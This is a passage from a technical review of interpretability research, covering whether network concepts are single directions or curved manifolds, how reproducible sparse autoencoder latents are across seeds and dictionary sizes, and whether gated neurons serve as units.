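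By this classification, an SAE's reconstruction error, a description that predicts when a latent is active, and the Wikipedia test of the French⇒Spanish direction are all associational evidence. Removing a circuit and observing a change in behaviour is interventional evidence, as is interchange intervention accuracy, which averages over many pairs of inputs. Joshi and colleagues argue that papers often describe evidence from one rung as if it came from a higher one, for instance by saying that an SAE has found the model's concepts.

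Neural networks have an advantage over most subjects of causal research because a researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed and see what the change does. A doctor cannot give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment. Testing whether a change in the concept would have altered the activations in the same way also requires a matching input that differs only in that concept, such as a faithful translation when the concept is language. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without such controlled data.

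The available interventions also limit which concepts anyone can distinguish. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that seem identical until someone brings a magnet near. If sentiment and topic always change together in the inputs, even a method with an identifiability guarantee may return a single variable that mixes them. Two methods can differ on such a variable simply because only one had pairs of inputs that separated sentiment from topic.

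## Whether one direction is enough for a concept

Most of the methods compared so far describe a concept with one number: the reading of a virtual neuron, the coefficient of an atom or the strength of a steering vector. A single number suits "French", since a text can be more or less French, but it suits "day of the week" less well because a week has no highest or lowest day. Researchers disagree on whether such concepts need a larger unit, such as a plane or a curve, or whether several directions are enough.

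### Days of the week on a circle

The debate took its current form when Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, reported that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day *n* lies at (cos(2π*n*/7), sin(2π*n*/7)) in some plane of the activation space:

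| Day | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) |

If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), the read vector (1, 0) gives Tuesday and Sunday the same reading, and likewise Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. Turning the vector 10 degrees toward Tuesday produces seven different readings, but Sunday's falls between Tuesday's and Wednesday's. Nor can adding a fixed vector **s** always move the activation to the next day, because adding it seven times would have to lead back to the start, which requires 7**s** = 0 and therefore **s** = 0. Moving one day later is a rotation by about 51 degrees, which adds (−0.38, 0.78) to Monday but (0, −0.87) to Thursday.

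Any plane can be described by two directions, so Engels and colleagues needed a criterion for when a plane holds one concept rather than two. They define a "feature" as a function from inputs to a vector, and call it reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude are independent parts, and a code with one coordinate per dog breed has parts that never occur together.

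No rotation makes the weekday coordinates independent. If they were independent, every value of one would occur with every value of the other, and the seven days would form a rectangular grid. But no rectangular grid with more than four points fits on a circle. The other test is less clear for seven separate points, because a line through any two of them already contains two-sevenths of the data. Engels and colleagues use graded versions of both tests.

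To search for such concepts, they grouped SAE atoms by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and scored the results. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They found few other interpretable examples and could not tell whether few exist or their method missed them.

They also tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a model can have this geometry without being able to calculate with it.

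These results contradict only the claim that every concept is a single direction. The circle lies in a plane, and its contribution can still add to those of other concepts.

### From neurons to subspaces

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, had already arranged the linear options in order of generality, from D1 to D4. Each step makes concepts harder to compare:

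| Step | A concept is | Gain | Cost in comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | one neuron | the units are given in advance | none within one network, since both methods can name the same neuron |
| D2 | one of several directions at right angles | a concept can involve many neurons | someone has to match the directions from the two methods |
| D3 | any direction | related concepts, such as parts of an animal, can overlap | the best read vector depends on the other concepts |
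| D4 | a subspace of any dimension | a concept can vary in several ways | there is no single reading, and the subspaces can differ in size |

The length of an activation vector's projection onto a subspace measures how much of the vector lies in that subspace, but not its position there. For the weekday circle, this length is 1 for all seven days, so it indicates that a text mentions a day but not which one. Vielhaben and colleagues compare two subspaces using the Grassmann distance, which combines several angles between them.

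A larger subspace can also explain more just because it has more dimensions. Vielhaben and colleagues measure completeness as the share of a class's weight vector, by squared length, that lies in the span of the concepts. A single "concept" consisting of the whole space would score 1. In the last hidden layer of a ResNet50 image classifier, reaching 0.5 took either an average of 4.8 subspaces with 44 dimensions each or 147 principal components. They call the subspaces the more concise explanation because there are 30 times fewer concepts, but the subspaces use more dimensions in total, about 210 compared with 147.

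Their qualitative results are more persuasive, but they mainly support dropping the requirement that subspaces be at right angles to each other. For a picture of a golden retriever, subspaces without this requirement separated the head from the fur, while principal components and subspaces of the same size with the requirement did not.

Vielhaben and colleagues chose the last hidden layer because only a linear classifier follows it, and they argue that such a classifier cannot separate anything more general than flat subspaces. They left curved structures in earlier layers as an open question.

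### How latents tile a curve

A manifold is a smooth curve or surface. The weekday circle is a one-dimensional manifold, since one number, the angle, specifies a position on it, although no single direction does. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the linear representation hypothesis to such shapes:

**a** = **f**₁(*m*₁) + **f**₂(*m*₂) + …

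Here each *m* is a position on one concept's manifold, **f** maps that position to a point in activation space, and only a few concepts are present at once. If every manifold is a straight ray, the formula reduces to the usual sum of directions.

By their definition, an SAE captures a manifold with precision ε if a small, fixed group *S* of atoms can rebuild every point on it:

‖**a** − Σ *z*ᵢ**d**ᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summing over the atoms in *S*

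The group is allowed at most as many atoms as the dimension of the flat subspace that contains the manifold, which is two for the weekday circle. This limit is strict because SAE coefficients cannot be negative. Two atoms can therefore reach only a wedge of the plane, so a circle around zero needs three atoms unless an offset moves it into the wedge.

An SAE with more atoms can instead tile the manifold, using different atoms for different regions, and the sparsity penalty can encourage this. Three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart, one of them pointing at Monday, can reconstruct the whole circle, but reconstructing Tuesday then takes coefficients of 1.07 and 0.90, whereas an atom pointing straight at Tuesday takes only a coefficient of 1. Seven atoms, one per day, therefore give a sparser code, but no single atom shows that the days form a cycle.

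Bhalla and colleagues call this extreme case shattering. In the intermediate case, dilution, many overlapping atoms are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised SAE captures a *k*-dimensional subspace if, among other conditions, the dictionary's coherence is below 1/(2*k* − 1), which is one third for a plane. The theorem does not cover the seven-day dictionary because its neighbouring atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.62.

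One test on artificial data used 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, embedded in a 128-dimensional space. Top-K SAEs with 512 latents captured the manifolds best with about four active latents per input. With fewer, the SAEs shattered the manifolds, and with many more, they diluted them. The same concepts can therefore look compact or fragmented depending on how many active latents the trainer allows.

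They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens and allowing 64 to 256 active latents. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the latent that explained the most remaining variance. On average, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents passed the manifold's dimension, then levelled off, which indicates dilution. They analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance overall, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE captures a manifold compactly.

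Calendar years show how reading latents one at a time can miss a concept. Most of the SAEs had some latents that were active for years with a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Someone who looked at only one latent could correctly label it "year ending in 3" without learning that it is part of a representation of the year. A search for a single "1943" latent might find none, even if a group of latents encoded that year precisely. Raising one latent alone could also push the activation vector off the curve.

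Reading latents in groups requires a way to find the groups. Bhalla and colleagues tested five measures of similarity on colours, days and temperatures. Two measures based on which latents are active together separated the three concepts, but cosine similarity between atoms, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not. The test used only three latents per concept, which the researchers had selected using labels.

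One of the successful measures came from an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of latents is linked after accounting for the others. Without labels, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific writing. Bhalla and colleagues still consider grouping latents a workaround until methods exist that look for manifolds directly.

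### The geometry each SAE assumes

The results also depend on the type of SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that an encoder's activation function limits the shape of the region where a latent can be active. A latent can match a concept only if the concept has a compatible shape, which is why no single ReLU latent could separate grey from the four colours in the earlier example.

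A Top-K SAE activates the same number of latents, *k*, for every input, so it works best if all concepts have the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues tested this with five clusters of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. The SAE explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the cluster's dimension. A *k* chosen to suit the 6-dimensional cluster was therefore too small for the others, and a *k* large enough for the 126-dimensional cluster used far more latents than the 6-dimensional one needed.

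ReLU SAEs could adjust the number of active latents and handled most of these clusters well. But in another test, where a flat boundary could not isolate one of the clusters, their best latents never exceeded an F1 of 0.5.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, in which each latent responds to the distance between the activation vector and a learned prototype. It reached an F1 of 1 on that cluster and on several classes of real photographs. However, it assumes that distance separates concepts, and it can split one concept into several. An SAE's failure to find a concept is weak evidence that the network lacks it, unless the SAE could have represented a concept of that shape. Comparing two SAEs on the same list of concepts can also favour the one whose assumptions fit those concepts.

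### Steering directions that depend on the input

On a curve, the vector that changes a concept depends on the starting point. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses this to steer text-to-image models. The method learns a curve **γ** and an encoder that gives each activation vector a position *z* on it. To raise the concept's strength by α, it adds

**γ**(*z* + α) − **γ**(*z*)

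If the curve is a straight line, **γ**(*z*) = **c** + *z***w**, increasing *z* by α always adds α**w**, an ordinary steering vector. If the curve bends, the direction of the added vector depends on *z*, so a concept can have a single strength without having a single direction.

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a concept's direction varies between inputs to language models. For each of 20 concepts, they combined five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions to get 500 difference vectors per layer. They define a concept's granularity as the average cosine similarity between vectors for the same question, divided by the average over all pairs of vectors.

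Suppose two prompt pairs both give the vector (1, 0) for one question and (0, 1) for another. The average similarity between vectors for the same question is 1. The four vectors form six pairs, two with a similarity of 1 and four with a similarity of 0, so the overall average is 1/3 and the granularity is 3. The mean vector, (0.5, 0.5), is 45 degrees from the direction needed for either question.

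Concepts with higher granularity tended to have lower steering scores even at the best settings found (correlation −0.46), and finding good settings tended to take more trials (correlation 0.44). Each correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. *Curveball Steering* (2026) similarly reports that steering vectors computed for separate clusters of activations differed substantially from the vector computed for all the activations together.

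However, a direction that rotates between inputs doesn't prove that the concept is curved. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang et al., 2026) assumes that every concept has a fixed direction but that even logically independent concepts can overlap. Producing fluent text with the desired concept may then require changing other concepts too, and which ones depends on the input.

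In the earlier example with French and formality, one text might need only one more unit of French, a change of (1, 0). Another might also need to be one unit more formal to sound natural, which makes the change (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). The two changes are 27 degrees apart, although the write vector for French is (1, 0) in both cases. Experiments by Gao and colleagues on 100 concepts were consistent with their account.

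Robertson and colleagues also defend single directions, arguing that a useful one often exists but at a layer and strength that are hard to find. When they searched only the 15 layers where the difference vectors agreed most, the average number of trials fell from 13.7 to 8.2 and the final steering score barely changed. A poor result at one fixed layer may therefore mean that the search missed a useful direction, rather than that the concept has none.

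### A ring or seven spokes

The best causal evidence for treating a curve as the unit comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and fitted one curve through the average activation vectors for the seven answers and another through the average output probabilities. They did the same for months, letters and ages. Distances along the two curves were closely correlated, and straight-line distances between activation vectors were a poorer match:

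| | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday and then Wednesday likely on the way. Steering in a straight line made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours. This may be because the straight line passes close to the centre of the ideal circle, where no day stands out. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22).

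In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) question whether the points between days represent anything in the model. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at layer 28, near the output, where changes to the activation vector affect the output probabilities fairly directly. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 of the same model, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between.

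Adding a clock time to a sentence, to test whether an input could fall between two days, shifted the day's position by at most 6.3 degrees. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts, and neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the position halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours.

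Prompts that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activation along one day's spoke towards the centre of the ring, so they also left the gaps between days empty. In web text, the positions for each day were widely scattered, but most of this scatter came from context that shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, seven separate clusters remained.

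This is good evidence that weekdays are represented as seven states arranged in a circle, not as a continuous ring. It may not apply to other concepts, because the names of the days are already discrete.

The model may not calculate with the weekday circle either. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 and then converting 14 to February. The month circle is present at the word "August", but the circle for the answer appears only several layers after the addition. When they inserted the model's internal result for an ordinary sum such as 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model named the corresponding month in at least 40 per cent of cases.

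This explains how changing the circle at the input can change the answer even if the model does not rotate anything. Single directions are still not enough, though, because the addition uses circular codes for numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

### What would decide between them

Those who prefer directions can reply that using several of them loses nothing. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a multi-dimensional feature can always be expressed as a sum of one-dimensional parts. Seven virtual neurons can also identify the seven days, one for each day. For example, a neuron with the read vector (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.8 is active only for Monday, since the next-highest readings, for Tuesday and Sunday, are 0.62.

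One-dimensional units are easier to count, label and compare. Anyone who accepts larger units must first decide whether the week counts as one concept, two dimensions or seven values. But a list of seven directions omits the order of the days. For a continuous concept such as temperature, the number of directions may depend more on the size of the sparse autoencoder than on the network.

A test to distinguish a manifold from a family of related directions should use a concept with real intermediate values, such as temperature. Suppose a researcher fits a curve to activations for 10, 20 and 30 degrees, leaving out 15. If the model represents temperature as a manifold, activations for texts about 15 degrees should fall on the curve between 10 and 20. Moving another text's activation to that point, at an early layer, should also make the model continue as if the temperature were 15. If the model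 has only a family of related directions, the output should instead switch abruptly from 10 to 20, or mix answers suited to each.

Bhalla and colleagues found that outputs for temperature and colour changed smoothly as they moved between known values in representation space, which favours a manifold. But a gradual shift from one answer to another would also look smooth, so the test has to compare the output at the halfway point with the model's output for a real intermediate input. Weekdays fail the closest available version of this test.

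## Whether repeated training yields the same concepts

If a concept is in the network, a researcher who repeats the search should find it again. If one SAE learns a latent for French text, a second SAE trained on the same activations should learn one too, and so should a larger SAE. The theorems about hidden causes give conditions under which only one answer is possible, and researchers train SAEs repeatedly to check whether they get the same answer in practice. Most studies vary the seed, the number that determines an SAE's random starting weights. The network and its activations stay the same, so any disagreement between runs comes from the SAE.

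### How to decide that two atoms match

An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so latent 12 in one run has nothing to do with latent 12 in the next. Researchers match them by cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is simply the dot product. Suppose that two runs each return three atoms in a plane, at these angles from the horizontal axis:

| | Run 2: −50° | Run 2: 10° | Run 2: 80° |
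|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: 0° | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| Run 1: 30° | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Run 1: 90° | −0.77 | 0.17 | 0.98 |

One way to match atoms is to pair each with its nearest neighbour in the other run. The similarities are then 0.98, 0.94 and 0.98, but the atoms at 0° and 30° share a partner. One-to-one matching pairs each atom with a different partner so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Here that pairing is the diagonal of the table, with similarities of 0.64, 0.94 and 0.98.

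The number of shared atoms depends on the threshold. With one-to-one matching, the runs share all three atoms at a threshold of 0.6, two at 0.7 and one at 0.95. With nearest neighbours, they share three at 0.7 and two at 0.95.

In large dictionaries, the choice of rule matters less. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found almost the same share of matches with both rules. The usual threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. This is strict in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) found that no pair of atoms reached 0.7 when one of two dictionaries was rotated at random.

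A match at 0.7 is therefore unlikely to be an accident, but the two atoms need not be interchangeable. The read and write vectors for French in the earlier example, (1, −1) and (1, 0), are not interchangeable, yet their cosine similarity is 0.71. To guard against this, Paulo and Belrose compare both the encoder rows and the atoms, and count a latent as shared only if both comparisons give it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. The other studies of seeds described here compare only the atoms, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose.

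### Different seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained Top-K SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. On a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30 per cent of them. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared 42 per cent. The unmatched share fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

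Some of the unmatched latents represented concepts that people would recognise, so a single run can miss such concepts. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and then use the description to predict which texts would activate it. Latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but some unmatched ones also scored well. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and predictions from its description were correct for 86.5 per cent of the test texts. Its similarity to its assigned partner in the other run was only 0.10.

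Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs with a penalty on coefficient size overlapped more than Top-K SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the training loss, which has many local optima, so different starting points lead to different solutions. In the conference version, Paulo and Belrose (2026) add that the Top-K function may make this worse because it is discontinuous, setting a latent to zero as soon as it is no longer among the *k* largest.

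### Different dictionary sizes

A larger SAE may differ from a smaller one only by adding detail. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units do not break down into smaller ones). They compared eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two on Gemma 2 2B.

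To test completeness, Leask and colleagues copied latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. Latents without a close match in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 such latents when compared with the 768-latent SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure". The cut-off for a close match was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. They chose both values after exploring the data, so the counts partly reflect that choice.

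Many of the other latents were narrower versions of existing ones, which is the feature splitting described earlier. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three latents in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. But some latents in the larger SAEs were close to several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that they combine concepts instead of dividing them. A larger dictionary may therefore do more than split a smaller one's concepts into finer ones.

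The sparsity penalty favours such combinations, as it did with the atom for "dog with ball". In an illustration by Leask and colleagues, a small SAE has six latents, one for each of three colours and three shapes, while a larger SAE has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The larger SAE has no latent for "blue", so it does not refine the smaller one.

To look for such combinations in GPT-2, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the atoms of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE reconstructed each atom from about four of its own 2,304 units. It split the atom for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of an atom's units picked the right atom from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

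This is good evidence that the latents of large SAEs are often not atomic. It doesn't identify the atomic units, because a meta-SAE is also an SAE whose size researchers chose, and this one left 45 per cent of the variance in the dictionary atoms unexplained. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task and leave open whether canonical units exist.

### Lost atoms in a recovered region

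When an atom does not reappear, the new dictionary may not cover that part of activation space, or may cover it with different atoms. Suppose one run covers a plane with atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with atoms at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each atom's nearest neighbour in the other run is 60 degrees away, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no atoms match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both runs can reconstruct every vector in the plane.

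Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often the same latents reappeared across 96 Top-K SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and 10 per cent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

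Removing a sample of the unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling more than meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents.

An artificial test confirmed that crowding directions into one plane is enough to make SAEs learn different atoms from run to run. The test used 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 confined to a single plane and the other 80 unrestricted. SAEs recovered the unrestricted directions in nearly every run, but atoms for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

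In GPT-2, the unstable atoms effectively occupied 59 to 65 per cent of the dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. The main directions of one run's unstable atoms also described other runs' unstable atoms nearly as well as that run's own. This supports the idea of a shared region, but the region is large. It covers about 460 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or 60 per cent, and even a random subspace of that size contains, on average, 60 per cent of a vector's squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises in this way.

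### Sets of active latents

If single latents are unreliable, the set of latents active on an input might be a better unit. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether such sets change as expected when a noun gains adjectives, using a single SAE rather than several trained with different seeds. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add latents and leave those for "shovel" active. They built 200 sequences in which a noun gained up to five compatible adjectives, put each phrase into the sentence "This is a …", and compared the latents active on the noun.

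In the main example, an SAE with 16,000 latents on Gemma 3 270M, the longer phrases typically switched off 20 to 60 per cent of the noun's latents. This share grew with the number of adjectives, and other models of up to 27 billion parameters showed similar trends. Top-K SAEs could not have passed this test because each new latent must displace an old one, but the SAEs here had no such limit.

In the middle layers, about 60 per cent of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. On the noun, most of these had fallen to near their threshold and were not strongly negative. The network may have finished using the information at that position. The result therefore does not show that the SAE is wrong, but it makes sets of active latents hard to compare across runs. For example, the latents active on "shovel" could differ between two SAEs by no more than they differ within one SAE when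 "yellow" is added.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the latents most important to a language model were less likely to recur across seeds than latents in general, although the most important concepts should be the easiest to find again. Delisle and Tan measured importance by setting each latent to zero in turn and recording how much worse the model predicted text. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, seeds shared only 5 to 11 per cent of the 50 most important latents, compared with 47 to 63 per cent of the whole dictionary.

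Their explanation starts with massive activations, a few entries of the activation vector that are extremely large on certain tokens, often the first in a text. Because of them, a single direction can account for more than 90 per cent of the variance in the activations. An SAE has to reconstruct this direction accurately, but a Top-K SAE can do so in many ways.

Suppose the activation vector is (12, 0, 0). One training run might reconstruct it from the atoms (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), and another from (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), with every coefficient equal to 10. Both reconstructions are perfect because the sideways parts cancel, but each atom from one run has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with each atom from the other. Removing the first atom from the first run leaves (6, −8, 0). The sideways error of 8 can badly disrupt the network, so the atom looks important even though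 it doesn't represent anything in particular.

If this account is correct, a penalty on coefficient size should help, because a single atom along (1, 0, 0) needs a coefficient of 12, whereas the pair needs 20 in total. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6 to 95 per cent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised this share to between 73 and 99.5 per cent in all the affected models. In two Gemma models where that direction was less dominant, runs with different seeds already shared about 90 per cent of the top 50.

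The evidence for this mechanism is strong, but it covers only the latents that jointly rebuild the dominant direction, about 1 per cent of the active dictionary. After that direction is removed, seeds still share only 44 to 68 per cent of the whole dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents at random and would rarely have picked the few dozen that rebuild the direction, which explains how they could find that stable latents matter more.

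### Crowded atoms

Lim and colleagues looked for properties of a single run that predict which latents will recur. They expected isolated atoms to be stable. In a crowded region, such as the plane with three atoms, a run can rotate the atoms together and still cover the same vectors, whereas an isolated direction seems to allow only one atom.

In a test using three seeds for Pythia-70M with 8,192 latents, crowded latents were more likely to recur. A latent's crowding was its average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A randomly chosen stable latent was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one in 82 per cent of cases. How often a latent was active predicted stability much less well, at 61 per cent on the same measure.

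Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run needs several atoms to represent. Crowding could also make matches above the threshold easy to get, even between atoms that represent different concepts. To check, they compared the tokens on which matched latents were active. The typical correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best, so matched latents seem to represent the same concept.

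Crowding predicts stability, but nobody has made atoms more or less crowded to see whether their stability changes. The finding also seems to conflict with the account of Gerasimov and colleagues, in which unstable atoms share a smaller region. Both findings could be true, because a region with hundreds of dimensions has room for thousands of atoms that are far from their neighbours.

### One dictionary for several models

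Two networks have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions, so cosine similarity between their atoms isn't meaningful. One solution is to train a single SAE on several networks. Universal sparse autoencoders give each network its own encoder and dictionary but use a shared set of latents. Each latent has a different atom in each network, but counts as one concept because the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the other networks' activations from one network's code.

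Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, go further and use the same atoms for all networks. A fixed random map first brings each network's activation vectors to the same length, and a common encoder computes the code **z**. Each latent also has a learned gate *g* between 0 and 1, which divides its coefficient between a shared dictionary and a private one for each network:

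**â** = Σ *gᵢzᵢ* **d**ᵢ(shared) + Σ (1 − *gᵢ*)*zᵢ* **d**ᵢ(private)

A shared concept is a latent whose gate is close to 1. Training penalises differences between the shared codes that the networks produce for the same part of an image.

For three vision models, ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the shared dictionary alone explained 54 per cent of the variance on ImageNet, and both dictionaries together explained 60 per cent. An ordinary SAE trained on one model explained 71 per cent. Zhu and Luo compare their 54 per cent with 20 and 41 per cent for two earlier methods, but those two figures are for reconstructing one network's activations from another network's code, which is harder than reconstructing them from the network's own code, as Zhu and Luo did.

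Better evidence comes from a search test that used the shared reconstruction of an image in one model to find the same image among another model's reconstructions. This worked up to a hundred times better than with the private dictionaries, although success rates remained low. The shared codes evidently carry information that the models have in common. But the training objective required agreement, so the number of shared latents doesn't measure how many concepts the networks share. Agreement between networks within one training run also doesn't show whether a second run would produce the same shared atoms.

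### What the disagreement is evidence for

When SAEs trained with different seeds produce different latents, the latents of a single SAE cannot be a complete list of the network's concepts. The concepts may still be in the network, because a new seed changes only the SAE. In the small examples above, two runs had no atom in common even though both reconstructed the activations perfectly.

Much of the disagreement between seeds seems to come from the training objective. In eight language models, Delisle and Tan found that ReLU SAEs with a penalty on the coefficients shared 69 to 85 per cent of their latents between seeds, while Top-K SAEs shared 46 to 66 per cent. More stable SAEs can be less accurate. At similar sparsity on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAE explained 83 per cent of the variance, while their Top-K SAE explained 89 per cent. They avoided most of this drop in accuracy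 by collecting the atoms that recurred most often across many runs and briefly training a new SAE that started from them.

Even with a better objective, the concepts would still depend on dictionary size. The penalty that helps seeds agree also favours combined atoms such as "blue square". Paulo and Belrose cite Leask and colleagues for agreement of more than 90 per cent between seeds on GPT-2, the same model in which the latents changed with dictionary size. SAE training can therefore be reproducible at every dictionary size and still produce different concepts at different sizes.

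Subspaces would make sense as units where several sets of atoms cover the same small region, as in the plane. But large subspaces overlap by chance, so researchers would have to compare the overlap with that of random subspaces of the same size.

Agreement between seeds also provides a baseline for comparing different methods. Two training runs of the same SAE on Pythia-160M, with different seeds, shared 42 per cent of their latents. If an SAE and another method shared 42 per cent by the same measure, that would not be evidence that the other method finds different concepts.

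## Whether the model's own neurons are the right units

Retraining an SAE can change its latents, but the neurons in the network's feed-forward blocks stay the same. Researchers moved away from neurons because many are polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field switched to directions and dictionaries. In 2026, several groups reopened the question, arguing that real neurons already carry concepts, so researchers often don't need virtual ones. Their results depend heavily on what they count as one concept.

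### Two units in one neuron

The feed-forward neurons in the earlier examples have one read vector followed by a ReLU. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma language models use gated neurons, which have two:

*z* = φ(**w**₁ · **a**) × (**w**₂ · **a**)

Here **a** is the activation vector that enters the block and φ is a smooth version of ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate, and the second can be positive or negative.

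Suppose **w**₁ = (1, 0) and **w**₂ = (0, 1), with an ordinary ReLU as φ. The activation vector (3, 3) gives *z* = 9, and (3, −3) gives *z* = −9. If the first entry is negative, the gate is closed and *z* is zero. Among activation vectors of the same length, *z* is most positive along (1, 1) and most negative along (1, −1), which are at right angles. The neuron's output is *z* times a fixed write vector **s**, so it adds 9**s** in the first case and −9**s** in the second.

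*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) counts each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign, which others call the neuron's poles. The texts at one pole may be unrelated to those at the other, so a researcher who groups them together can mistake two coherent units for a single incoherent one.

### Circuits as small as an SAE's

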